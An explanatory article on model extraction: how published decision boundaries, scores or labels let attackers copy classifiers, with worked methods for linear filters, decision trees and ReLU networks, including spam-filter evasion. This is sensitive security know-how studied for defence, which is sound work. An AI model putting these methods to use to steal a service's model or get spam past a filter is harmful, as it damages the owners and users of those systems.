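# Model extraction risks from publishing the full decision boundary of a machine learning classifier

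## What a decision boundary is and what it means to copy a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. An email provider uses one to separate spam from legitimate mail, and a bank may use one to decide which loan applicants to accept. Developers usually build a classifier by machine learning. They choose a general form with adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure sets the weights so that the model classifies a large collection of examples correctly. The finished model can be worth a lot of money, so many owners keep the weights secret and let outsiders use the classifier only through an online service. Tramèr et al. (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied services that charge for each prediction and showed that customers could rebuild several common kinds of model from the predictions they bought.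 This is an example of model extraction, which means building a copy of a model from its answers, or from other disclosed information, without access to its files.

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer switches from one class to another. Outsiders normally find points on the boundary one at a time by querying the classifier. Publishing the whole boundary makes those queries unnecessary. How much this helps someone copy the classifier depends on what kind of copy they want and on what is actually published.

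### A spam filter with two features

Suppose a filter uses only two features of an email: u, the number of links per hundred words, and v, the number of exclamation marks per hundred words. It computes 2u + v and marks the email as spam if the total is above 5. An email with u = 2 and v = 2 scores 6 and goes to the spam folder. One with u = 1 and v = 2 scores 4 and gets through. If we plot u on the horizontal axis and v on the vertical axis, every email is a point and the decision boundary is the straight line 2u + v = 5.

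Real filters can be nearly this simple. According to SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the open-source filter runs a list of tests on each email, adds up the points for the tests that match, and declares the email spam if the sum reaches a threshold. In *Adversarial Learning*, an early study of attacks on spam filters, Lowd and Meek (2005) define a linear classifier more generally by a vector w, which holds one weight per feature, and a threshold T. The classifier flags the input x when w · x > T.

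Classifiers with several classes, and neural networks in particular, compute one raw score per class, called a logit, and choose the class with the highest. The two-feature filter works this way if spam gets the logit 2u + v − 5 and legitimate mail always gets 0. A standard formula, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The boundary consists of the inputs at which two classes tie for the highest logit. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) resolve ties in favor of the class with the lower number.

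A neural network computes its logits in layers of small units. In a ReLU network, the type studied in most research on exact extraction, each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant. If the result is positive, the unit is "on" and outputs that result. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. For example, we could add to the spam filter a unit that outputs u − 1 when u is above 1 and zero otherwise, and give it a weight of 3. Where u is below 1, the unit is off and the boundary is still 2u + v = 5. Where u is above 1, the total becomes 2u + v + 3(u − 1), so the boundary is the steeper line 5u + v = 8. The boundary bends where the two lines meet, at u = 1, v = 3.

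Large ReLU networks behave the same way, with many more pieces. The input space divides into cells, one for each pattern of units being on or off, and within each cell the whole network is a linear function of its input plus a constant. The decision boundary must therefore be flat inside each cell, and it typically changes direction where it enters the next, as Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) point out in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*.

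### What an attacker sees

A query is one input sent to a classifier to see its output. Outputs differ in how much information they contain. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguished five levels, which Carlini and colleagues later numbered S1 to S5. The table's example is an email for which a three-class filter computes logits of 2 for spam, 1 for newsletter and 0 for personal mail.

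| Level | What the answer contains | Answer for the example email |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | The most likely class only (a hard label) | Spam |
| S2 | The most likely class and its probability | Spam 0.67 |
| S3 | The k most likely classes and their probabilities | For k = 2: spam 0.67, newsletter 0.24 |
| S4 | All classes and their probabilities | Spam 0.67, newsletter 0.24, personal 0.09 |
| S5 | All logits | Spam 2, newsletter 1, personal 0 |

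An attacker gains little from S5 over S4 if the service reports probabilities precisely, because their logarithms equal the logits up to a constant common to all classes. An attacker loses much more in the drop to S1. With two classes, a hard label carries a single bit, and almost everywhere it stays the same under small changes to the input, so the attacker cannot measure how fast a score is rising or falling.

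At S1, an attacker can only watch for the label to change. Given one spam email and one legitimate email, the attacker can test the point halfway between them, keep the half whose ends still have different labels, and repeat. Twenty queries locate a point on the boundary to within a millionth of the distance between the two emails.

In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) regard S1 as the realistic case on the grounds that services usually hide logits. But the services that Tramèr and colleagues attacked returned confidence values with their predictions, and omitting those values still allowed harmful extraction. By default, SpamAssassin writes the verdict, total score, threshold and names of the matching tests into the header of every email, which gives anyone who can read the header more than S5.

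### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

People who copy a classifier want different things from the copy. Jagielski and colleagues separate three aims:

- **Accuracy** is the share of inputs, drawn from the real task, on which the copy gives the correct answer.
- **Fidelity** is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong.
- **Functional equivalence** means that the copy gives the same answer as the original on every possible input.

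A copy's accuracy and fidelity can differ when the original makes mistakes. Suppose a two-class email filter is right on 95% of emails and its copy is right on 97%. They disagree on the emails that exactly one of them gets wrong. If all the copy's errors are also errors of the original, they disagree on 2% of emails; if no errors coincide, they disagree on 8%. Fidelity is therefore between 92% and 98%. A copy with no errors would have a fidelity of 95%.

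Which of these matters depends on the attacker's motive. A companion essay, *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020), distinguishes theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants to stop paying for the service or to sell a rival one, so a copy that corrects some of the original's mistakes is even better. Someone doing reconnaissance is preparing a further attack and most needs the copy to reproduce those mistakes. For example, a spammer who uses a copy of a spam filter to find a message that gets through needs the same message to get past the original, and a more accurate copy may block messages that the original would let through. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also describes extraction as often a step towards other attacks.

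Reconnaissance can also require less than a full copy of the classifier. The spammers Lowd and Meek modelled needed only one point on the other side of the boundary, a message that the filter would let through and that was close to the one they really wanted to send.

A fidelity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs it was measured on. Jagielski and colleagues trained several networks on the same labels from one target model, using a dataset of small clothing pictures, and varied only the random elements of training. The networks agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures but on only 60.2% of inputs made of random values. The lower figure doesn't matter to a thief, because customers don't send in random values, but it rules out a claim of functional equivalence. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, accordingly recommends testing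 on inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space before anyone claims to have recovered the function. Even that test can miss small regions where the models differ, since 100,000 random inputs have about a 90% chance of never landing in a region that fills a millionth of the space.

Jagielski and colleagues proved that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even when both sets of weights are known, so no efficient method works in all cases unless the central conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. (NIST cites the paper as showing that extraction itself is NP-hard, but the theorem doesn't establish that.) Researchers therefore use approximate equivalence instead. Ito and colleagues count a copy as equivalent up to ε if its labels match the original's with probability at least 1 − ε on a stated distribution of inputs.

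### A published boundary as unlimited free queries

If the owner publishes the full boundary and one label for each region it encloses, anyone who has both can answer every hard-label query that the classifier could answer, except for ties on the boundary, which the tie rule settles. Any input x that is not on the boundary lies in a region that contains a point with a published label. A path inside that region connects the point to x without meeting the boundary. By definition, the classifier's answer changes only at the boundary, so x has the published label.

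Each region needs a label, because one class can occupy several separate regions. But with only two classes, one region's label determines all the others, because the predicted class changes at each boundary crossing.

Publishing the boundary therefore amounts to giving attackers unlimited free queries at level S1 that the owner cannot see. The usual defences all act on queries. Jagielski and Papernot observe that each label an attacker collects may cost money and may raise the chance of detection. NIST's mitigations include limiting the number of queries and detecting suspicious ones, though it warns that determined attackers with enough resources can get around them. An attacker who has the boundary avoids both the charges and the defences, because they don't need to query the owner's system.

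Unlimited queries can also reveal more than a very large number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues constructed small networks whose output is zero everywhere except in one tiny pocket of the input space. For a version with 30 hidden units and inputs that take 256 values each, an attacker would need on the order of 10²⁴ queries to find the pocket, even at level S5. If the classifier's label changes in that pocket, a published boundary includes the pocket's outline, so the attacker doesn't have to search for it.

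In terms of the three aims, someone who holds the boundary has functional equivalence for hard labels, and therefore perfect fidelity on any set of inputs. The copy makes the same mistakes as the original, so it is exactly as accurate. Holding the boundary is equivalent to being able to query the classifier, with two practical limits. First, a published boundary describes the classifier on the day of publication, whereas someone with access to the live service can query it again after each update. Second, an attacker needs to know how a real object is converted into features. Lowd and Meek assume this knowledge, but concede that it is hard to get in some domains.

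The boundary does not directly give the logits or the confidence. If both logits of the two-feature filter are multiplied by ten, the spam logit of the email with u = 2 and v = 2 rises from 1 to 10 and its spam probability from 0.73 to above 0.9999, but the boundary stays at 2u + v = 5. Developers rescale logits in this way to correct overconfident models, and Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, confirm that doing so changes no hard prediction. Ito and colleagues note that an attacker who sees only labels also cannot detect the same quantity added to all logits. Not having the confidence doesn't hinder an attacker who only wants the classifier's labels, but it matters more to one who wants to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, because such attacks work better on a copy that reproduces the original's confidence.

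The decision boundary also doesn't directly reveal the classifier's weights. For a linear classifier this matters little, because the boundary determines the weights and threshold up to a common multiplier. For example, 4u + 2v > 10 and 2u + v > 5 give the same answers. In a ReLU network, halving a unit's incoming weights and bias and doubling its outgoing weights changes no answer, and neither does reordering the units within a layer. No set of answers can distinguish the original weights from these variants. Apart from these ambiguities, the shape of the boundary often does determine the weights, and attackers can work them out from its bends.

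### What "publishing the boundary" can mean

In practice, an owner who publishes a boundary usually publishes the formula or the model itself. For example, an old SpamAssassin score file lists the points for each test, which were tuned to misjudge about one legitimate email in 2,500 at the default threshold of 5.0. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) includes such scoring systems, along with decision trees and rule lists, among the models that people can inspect directly. Publishing the formula or model reveals scores and weights as well as the boundary. For a large neural network, it is also the only way to disclose the full boundary, because the boundary has far too many pieces to write out.

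An owner may instead publish a map over a few features, such as a chart of income against debt that shows the line between acceptance and refusal, with every other feature held at a typical value. If the classifier has only those two features, the map is the full boundary. Otherwise it is a slice, which shows the classifier's decisions only for inputs whose other features have exactly those typical values. Several slices together can reveal the entire boundary of a linear classifier. The slope of the line on each map gives the ratio of two weights, so for a classifier with 30 features, 29 maps are enough if they pair one feature of nonzero weight with each of the others and state the values at which the remaining features are held. No such count exists for a neural network, because the slope on one map may hold only near the values the owner chose for that map.

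The least complete form is a sample of boundary points. Two points determine the straight line of the two-feature filter, and n points in general position determine a flat boundary over n features. Where the boundary curves, the attacker has to guess its shape between the points. A lender discloses a point at or just past the boundary when it tells a refused applicant "you would have been accepted with an income of 32,000". The sample grows with each applicant who gets an explanation, though few owners would think of this as publishing anything.

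## Linear classifiers and decision trees on commercial prediction services

A flat boundary is the easiest kind to recover, because a few points on it determine all the others. Suppose a classifier with two features accepts an input when 2x₁ − x₂ is above 1 and rejects it otherwise. An attacker who knows the rule is linear but doesn't know its weights can hold x₂ at 0 and try values of x₁ between 0 and 3. The classifier accepts 1.5 and 0.75 but rejects 0.375, so the boundary lies between 0.375 and 0.75, and repeatedly halving that interval converges on 0.5. With x₂ held at 1, the same search converges on 1.0. The boundary therefore passes through (0.5, 0) and (1, 1), and the only straight line through both points is 2x₁ − x₂ = 1.

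At 20 queries per point, an attacker can locate the line to one part in a million with about 40 queries. The labels from these queries also show which side the classifier accepts.

To extract a linear classifier with d features, an attacker needs d independent boundary points, and finding each one takes about log₂(range/precision) queries. At 20 queries per point, a classifier with 30 features would take about 600. If the owner publishes the boundary, the attacker can read d points off it and solve d linear equations without making any queries. Publication therefore saves the attacker only a few hundred queries when a linear classifier has a moderate number of continuous features.

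### Getting spam past a linear filter

In Lowd and Meek's exact definition of the spammer's task, the attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks, one that it lets through, and the message x* that they would most like to send. Changing feature i of x* by one unit adds a penalty of aᵢ, so a message x has a total penalty of Σ aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢ*|. Among the messages that get through, the attacker has to find the one with the lowest penalty, or one with at most k times that penalty. The number of queries may grow only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers involved.

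When the features are continuous, their algorithm also recovers the weights in the process. It changes the features of the blocked message one at a time to match the permitted message, until the label switches. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight, and the algorithm measures the other weights relative to it. A binary search on this feature finds a point almost exactly on the boundary. The algorithm then changes the feature by one more unit, which moves the score a known distance from the threshold, and measures how far each other feature has to move to bring the score back. A feature that has to move twice as far as another has half the weight.

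In the example above, decreasing x₁ by one unit from (0.5, 0) gives (−0.5, 0). From there, x₂ has to fall to −2 before the label switches, so the weight of x₂ is half that of x₁, with the opposite sign. Once the attacker has all the weights, they can get past the filter at the lowest cost by changing only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost.

Real spam filters mostly record only whether a word is present or absent. Lowd and Meek proved that with such yes-or-no features, deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, even for someone who knows all the weights. But a spammer can evade the filter without settling that question for every word. If changing any word counts equally, a second algorithm finds a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes to the spammer's ideal message. It starts from a permitted message and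 repeatedly undoes one of its differences from the ideal message, or replaces two differences with one, as long as the result still gets through.

Lowd and Meek tried this on two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, which set their weights in different ways. They had trained both on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with almost 290,000 features. When the simulated spammer could add or remove any of 23,000 dictionary words, the median run took 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. With a list of the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000. More than half the messages found were within 17% of the lowest possible cost, and none was more than 50% above it. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the spammer never found a first word that switched the label.

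Each query here is an email to a test account, so sending even 10,000 is a nuisance. For comparison, Lowd and Meek worked out the fewest word changes needed by ranking the words by weight and making the most useful changes first. A spammer with a published list of weights could do the same without sending any test emails. Publication therefore saves this attacker far more effort than it saves someone copying a 30-feature classifier.

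### Solving for the weights at Amazon

Tramèr and colleagues were the first to demonstrate model extraction on commercial services. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, then attacked them through the ordinary customer interface. At Amazon, they used 650 queries to copy a logistic regression that recognised handwritten digits and 1,485 to copy one that predicted income from census data. At BigML, they used 1,150 queries to copy a decision tree for credit risk and 4,013 to copy one for how people like their steak. All four copies gave the same label as the original on every input tested. The Amazon queries cost 7 cents for the digits model and 15 cents for the income model.

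The attack on Amazon works by solving equations. A logistic regression with two classes is a linear classifier that converts its score s into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Anyone who sees p can recover the score as s = ln(p/(1 − p)). Each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant, and d + 1 suitable answers are enough to solve for all of them.

If the classifier in the worked example reported probabilities, it would return 0.269 at (0, 0), 0.731 at (1, 0) and 0.119 at (0, 1), which correspond to scores of −1, 1 and −2. The constant is therefore −1 and the weights are 2 and −1. An attacker would need three queries instead of 40, and would also learn the scale of the weights, which the boundary alone does not determine. An attacker who already had the boundary of a logistic regression would need only one precise probability, at any point off the boundary, to find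 the scale.

The digits model had ten classes and 64 features, which makes 10 × 65 = 650 unknowns, and Tramèr and colleagues used one query per unknown. The income model took more work because Amazon first sorted each numeric feature into ranges. Before they could write down the equations, the attackers had to find the edges of those ranges by watching for jumps in the reported probability.

The number of queries needed to copy a linear model doesn't depend on how much data it was trained on. This is a problem for a service that hopes to recover the cost of training from its prediction fees.

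### Finding the paths of a decision tree

A decision tree applies a series of tests, each on one feature, until it reaches a leaf, which gives the prediction. For example, a lender's tree might reject anyone with an income of 30,000 or less, accept the others if their debts are at most 10,000, and reject the rest. With numeric features, each leaf corresponds to a rectangular box of inputs, and the boundary consists of flat pieces at right angles to the feature axes. Equation-solving fails on trees because the reported confidence is constant within each box and changes abruptly at the edges.

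BigML's confidence values depended on the training examples in each leaf, so different leaves usually had different values. Tramèr and colleagues used the label and confidence together to identify the leaf. Their path-finding attack starts from an arbitrary input, say an applicant with an income of 50,000 and debts of 5,000. It varies income alone and finds, by binary search, that the identifier changes at 30,000. It then varies debts alone and finds a change at 10,000. These two thresholds describe the leaf completely. The attack next takes an input from beyond each threshold, maps the leaf it falls in, and continues until it finds no new leaves. For a categorical feature, such as type of housing, it tries each value in turn.

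BigML also accepted inputs with some features left blank. When the tree tested a blank feature, the service returned an answer for that point in the tree. An attacker could start with a blank input, fill in one feature at a time to find which one the tree tested first, and work down from there. On a public BigML tree with 318 leaves, this cut the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609.

The attack can miss part of a tree when leaves share an identifier. The steak tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct identifiers. When path-finding used only queries with every feature filled in, the extracted copy matched the original on only 92% of test inputs. The match was complete when queries could leave features blank.

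Path-finding can also reveal splits that the decision boundary doesn't show. If the lender's tree split the refused applicants again at an income of 15,000, and refused both groups with different confidence, the attack would find the split, but the boundary would not show it because the label is the same on both sides. Someone with a tree's published boundary can build another tree that gives identical labels, but can't tell how many such splits the original contains.

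### What hiding the scores bought

The obvious response to these attacks is to return only labels. Tramèr and colleagues tested this for linear models with an adapted version of Lowd and Meek's search and with adaptive retraining, in which the attacker trains a provisional copy on a few labelled inputs, queries the inputs for which the copy's predictions are least certain, retrains it, and repeats. They did not test label-only attacks on trees, but *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) later did.

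| Target | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class linear models, average | 41 | 827 for over 99% agreement; 2,050 for the adapted Lowd–Meek search |
| Ten-class digits model | 650 | 65,000 for over 99.9% agreement |
| Decision tree, census data | 18,323 | 244,188 for similar accuracy |
| Decision tree, survey on happiness | 18,907 | 254,892 for similar accuracy |

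Hiding the scores of a linear model thus multiplied the number of queries an attacker needed by 20 to 100. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query, the cost of copying the digits model rises from 7 cents to $6.50, which is still not much of an obstacle. However, the extra queries do give the owner more chances to notice the attack.

Rounding the scores was even less effective. Rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places did not affect equation-solving attacks on multiclass models, and even at two places the attack did far better than label-only retraining. Rounding protected decision trees better because it gives more leaves the same identifier. For several of the BigML trees, rounding to three or four decimal places severely weakened the path-finding attack.

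The tree figures in the last column are less impressive than they look, because Chandrasekaran and colleagues reported the copies' accuracy rather than their fidelity. On the steak survey, their copy was right 73.1% of the time and the original only 52.1%. The two must have disagreed on at least 21% of the test inputs, so the copy was a poor replica even though it was better at the task.

Copying a tree exactly from labels alone can be much harder. For trees with yes-or-no features, Tramèr and colleagues calculated that path-finding takes a number of queries proportional to the number of leaves times the number of features. The best exact label-only method they knew of takes a number that grows with 2 to the power of the tree's depth. A leaf 30 questions deep contains only about one in a billion possible inputs, so an attacker who sees only labels may never find it. An approximate copy can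 ignore such a leaf, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues point to an older algorithm that learns approximate copies of these trees with a polynomial number of label queries. Publishing the boundary also reveals the deep leaves wherever their labels differ from those around them.

A service that answers each query with the nearest input that would have received a different label reveals more than a bare label but less than a published boundary. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) presents an exact attack on trees for this case. The attack starts with a box covering the whole input space. It submits the centre of the box and asks for the nearest input inside the box with a different label. If there is one, the attack cuts the box at the feature values where the two inputs differ and repeats the process on each part. If there is none, the whole box has one label and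 needs no more queries. The attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding on the same trees, but each answer gave it an exact boundary point that path-finding would have had to search for.

Someone with the full boundary can compute these nearest points without querying the service, so the same procedure turns a published boundary into a tree, though it may take a lot of computation. If the labels alternate from box to box, as on a chessboard, the procedure has to visit every box, and ten thresholds on each of five features make 11⁵ = 161,051 boxes.

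The method also works on random forests, which take a vote among many trees. Khouna and colleagues exactly recovered forests trained on a criminal-justice dataset, each as a single tree. The number of queries grew more slowly than the number of nodes in the forest, because large forests contain a lot of redundancy. Tramèr and colleagues had suspected that forests would be more resistant to extraction. Path-finding doesn't apply to them, because an input reaches a leaf in every tree at once.

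According to AWS's *What is Amazon Machine Learning?*, Amazon no longer updates the service that Tramèr and colleagues attacked in 2016 or accepts new users for it, and instead offers SageMaker AI, which lets customers build models and deploy them in a hosted environment. The prices and the automatic sorting into ranges therefore no longer apply, but the equations hold for any logistic regression that reports precise probabilities, wherever it runs. *BarkBeetle* (2025), a more recent paper on stealing decision trees, describes platforms like BigML as allowing queries with blank features.

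### Why attackers query near the boundary

Adaptive retraining comes from active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. Active learning researchers usually want to save experts' time, while someone extracting a model wants to save on fees, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues pointed out that the two problems are otherwise the same. The closest match is the version of active learning in which the learner can make up any input. Any algorithm for that version is also an extraction attack that uses the same number of queries.

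To copy a classifier that applies one threshold to a single feature, an attacker who chooses the queries needs far fewer examples than one who receives random labelled examples. If the copy may err on at most a share ε of inputs, the attacker needs roughly 1/ε random examples, because most fall far from the threshold and add no information. An attacker who always queries the middle of the remaining interval needs about log₂(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, that is 10 queries instead of about 1,000. The same principle holds in higher dimensions. Far from the boundary, all the classifiers that fit the answers so far give the same label, so a query there adds no information. Near the boundary they disagree, and a well-chosen query rules out about half of them.

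Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025) set out the bounds for linear classifiers in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*. If the boundary passes through the origin and the inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a normal distribution, a learner can find the boundary to within an error of ε using on the order of d·log(1/ε) labels, where d is the number of input dimensions. No method can do substantially better, because describing the boundary that precisely takes about that many bits and a two-class label supplies at most one. Learning from random examples would require about d/ε labels.

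In experiments, Chandrasekaran and colleagues extracted a two-class linear model with 64 features from labels alone in 900 queries, with an error of at most 0.0001 in the direction of the boundary. This is close to 64 × log₂(10,000), which is about 850. On a breast cancer dataset, their method needed 400 queries, less than half as many as Lowd and Meek's search, and was more precise.

When the boundary doesn't pass through the origin, one class may be rare, and the attacker first has to find an example of it. If a fraud detector flags one transaction in 10,000, an attacker who tries typical transactions at random will need about 10,000 queries to find one that is flagged. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that this search adds a term of about 1/p to the bound, where p is the share of the rarer class, unless the attacker can tolerate an error larger than p. The term disappears if the attacker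 already has a few examples of the rare class, as a spammer would. It also disappears if there is no noise and the service accepts extreme inputs, because changing a relevant feature far enough will eventually push a linear score across its threshold.

Much of the attacker's advantage depends on being free to make up inputs. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that attackers who can only choose from a pool of naturally occurring inputs need almost as many labels as they would with random examples, unless the pool is exponentially large in the number of features. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and a boundary that need not pass through the origin. A service that could reliably reject artificial inputs would therefore be much harder to copy, but publishing the boundary would remove this protection.

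Random errors in the answers help the owner much less. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random, they still extracted the 64-feature model with 36,546 queries, at a cost of $3.65. No paying customer would accept a classifier that was wrong that often. Noise that is heaviest near the boundary hindered their query-choosing attacks more, because those attacks send most of their queries there.

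## Recovering a neural network's weights from the shape of its boundary

A neural network's boundary is not flat, so a few points on it don't determine the rest. In a ReLU network, it consists of flat pieces, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can work out the network's weights from these bends. Their attack uses only hard labels, and under their assumptions the number of queries and computing steps grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

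Papers on this subject call the units neurons. A neuron's activation boundary is the set of inputs at which it switches between on and off. The decision boundary bends where it meets an activation boundary, and a point where they meet is called a dual point. In the spam filter with the extra unit, the line u = 1 was the activation boundary and the point u = 1, v = 3 was the dual point.

### Recovering networks before 2025

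*Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries* (Baum, 1991) gives a method for recovering the hidden units of a network with one hidden layer of threshold units, which output 1 when their weighted sum passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. The network's answer can change only where a hidden unit switches, so every point on the decision boundary also lies on a hidden unit's activation boundary. An attacker can find one such point by repeatedly halving the line segment between two differently labelled inputs, then find enough others close to it to solve linear equations for the unit's weights. Baum proved that this approach learns an approximate copy of any such network with up to four hidden units in polynomial time.

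The method also worked on larger networks. In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, Baum and Lang tested it on random networks with 200 inputs and 200 hidden units. In each of five trials, they found at least 197 hidden units, and the copy classified at least 98% of new inputs correctly. On another network they found only 46 of the 200, but the copy was still correct 99.7% of the time because the missing units mattered only for rare inputs.

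ReLU neurons are harder to find because their output grows steadily from zero at the activation boundary, so the label usually stays the same when a neuron switches. A typical point on the decision boundary therefore doesn't lie on any activation boundary, and the attacker has to look for points where the decision boundary bends.

A theorem by the mathematician Charles Fefferman concerns whether a network's full outputs, rather than its decision boundary, determine its weights. It covers networks whose neurons use the smooth, S-shaped function tanh. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, by Fefferman and Markel, explains that the exact numerical outputs for every input determine the number of layers and neurons and all the weights, except for the order of the neurons and certain changes of sign. The proof extends the output function to complex-number inputs and identifies each layer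 from the points where the function becomes infinite. The full paper, *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, states the result under "generic conditions", which rule out special cases such as weights of zero. Carlini and colleagues note that the theorem provides no effective procedure for finding the weights.

From 2020, cryptographers developed practical attacks on ReLU networks whose exact logits are available to the attacker. Many ciphers, like neural networks, alternate secret linear steps with publicly known nonlinear ones, so some of the same techniques apply. An attacker who sees logits can vary the input along a straight line and look for abrupt changes in the output's slope, which show that a neuron has switched on or off. An attacker who sees only hard labels can't observe these changes in slope.

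Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, were the first to recover ReLU networks from labels alone. They measured the flat pieces of the boundary at many points. For a network with n hidden neurons, a particular set of n + 1 pieces is enough to calculate all the weights, but they could not tell which pieces those were, so they had to try every combination. By their analysis, the computing time grows with about 2 to the power of n² + n. The number of queries grows with 2ⁿ, although Carlini and colleagues describe it as polynomial.

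Chen and colleagues' attack handled only networks with a single output, and the networks it recovered had at most four hidden neurons. One network had 100,489 parameters, but nearly all were weights connecting its 25,120 inputs to its four hidden neurons. The networks they trained on real images had two hidden neurons each.

### A network with two inputs

A small network shows how bends can reveal weights. It has two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output:

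f = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂) − 1

ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The classifier accepts an input when f is above 0. The last two neurons together give the absolute value of x₂. Where x₁ is negative, the boundary therefore consists of the two horizontal lines x₂ = 1 and x₂ = −1. Where x₁ is positive, it consists of the sloping lines x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ − x₂ = 1, which meet at (1, 0). The boundary is shaped like a bullet pointing right, with bends at (0, 1), (0, −1) and (1, 0).

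Suppose an attacker knows that the network has one layer of three hidden neurons but doesn't know the weights. The classifier rejects (−2, 0) and accepts (−2, 3), and repeatedly halving the segment between them finds the boundary at (−2, 1). A second search nearby finds (−1.9, 1), so this piece is horizontal. The attacker moves right along it, checking that inputs just above and just below still get different labels. Soon after x₁ = 0, the classifier accepts both, because the boundary has turned downwards. Two searches on the new piece show that it follows x₁ + x₂ = 1. This line meets x₂ = 1 at (0, 1), the dual point where the boundary bends. The attacker finds the other two bends in the same way.

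To recover a neuron, the attacker needs two bends on the same activation boundary. In two dimensions, any two points lie on a line, so every pair of bends is a candidate. The pair (0, 1) and (1, 0) gives the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, and the pair (0, −1) and (1, 0) gives x₁ − x₂ = 1. The attacker can rule out both lines because the decision boundary itself runs along them. The remaining pair, (0, 1) and (0, −1), gives x₁ = 0, which is the activation boundary of the first neuron. The attacker now knows that this neuron's weights are a multiple of (1, 0), which is the neuron's signature, but not whether the multiplier is positive or negative, which is its sign.

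The shape of the boundary also gives the sign. The pieces are horizontal where x₁ is negative, so the label there doesn't depend on x₁, but it does where x₁ is positive. The neuron must therefore be off when x₁ is negative and on when x₁ is positive.

This is easy to see here because no other neuron uses x₁. More generally, the direction perpendicular to a piece of the boundary is a combination of the other neurons' weights where the neuron is off, and also includes the neuron's own weights where it is on. Ito and colleagues turned this into a test that can determine the signs of all the neurons in a first layer when the layer has fewer neurons than inputs.

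Only one bend lies on the line x₂ = 0, so the attacker can't recover that line from a second point. But they can use the neuron they have already found. Switching it on adds the same amount to the coefficient of x₁ everywhere, so the two sloping pieces must have equal coefficients for x₁. This means f is c(x₁ + x₂ − 1) on one piece and c(x₁ − x₂ − 1) on the other, for the same constant c. These differ only in the x₂ term, so the bend at (1, 0) comes from the line x₂ = 0. Because f depends on x₂ on both sides of this line, and a single neuron would contribute nothing on its off side, the two remaining neurons must both switch there, with one on above the line and the other on below it. Carlini and colleagues exclude such coincidences by assuming that no two activation boundaries in a layer are parallel.

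Once the attacker knows the hidden neurons, the output layer is a linear classifier on their outputs. At the boundary points (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), exactly one neuron outputs 1 and the others output 0. Since f is 0 at each of these points, each output weight equals minus the constant. The classifier rejects (0, 0), so the constant is negative, and the attacker now knows f up to a positive multiplier.

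### Measuring the bends in a larger network

The full attack finds bends in much the same way. The attacker picks two random inputs with different labels and searches between them for a boundary point, then takes a small random step and searches again for another point on the same flat piece. The line through these two points stays on the boundary until the piece ends. The attacker follows it to locate the bend, then finds a point on the next piece.

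The attacker also has to measure which way each piece faces. Because each piece is flat, they can use much the same method that Lowd and Meek's spammer used to measure the weights of a linear filter. They step slightly off the boundary along one input, then search for how far each of the other inputs has to move to get back. This gives the equation of the piece up to a multiplier.

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so this takes 3,071 searches per piece. At 20 queries per search, the two pieces at a single bend take about 123,000 queries, and higher precision requires more. Someone with the exact published boundary could get both equations from it without sending any queries.

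Carlini and colleagues call the set of points that satisfy both equations the dual space. With d inputs, the dual space has d − 2 dimensions and lies inside the neuron's activation boundary, which has d − 1. With three inputs, the activation boundary is a plane and the dual space is a line in it. The plane could be at any angle around that line, like a door on its hinge. A second bend caused by the same neuron gives another line, and the two lines determine the plane.

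### Grouping the bends by neuron

The attacker can't see which neuron caused a bend, so they test pairs of bends to see whether they could lie on the same activation boundary. For each bend, let u be a point in the dual space and let T be a matrix whose d − 2 columns are independent directions along it. In the form given by Ito and colleagues, two bends in the first layer pass the test if

rank[T₁, T₂, u₁ − u₂] < d

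The rank is the number of linearly independent columns. If both dual spaces lie in the same flat activation boundary, every column is a direction within it, so the rank is at most d − 1. Otherwise, the rank is normally d.

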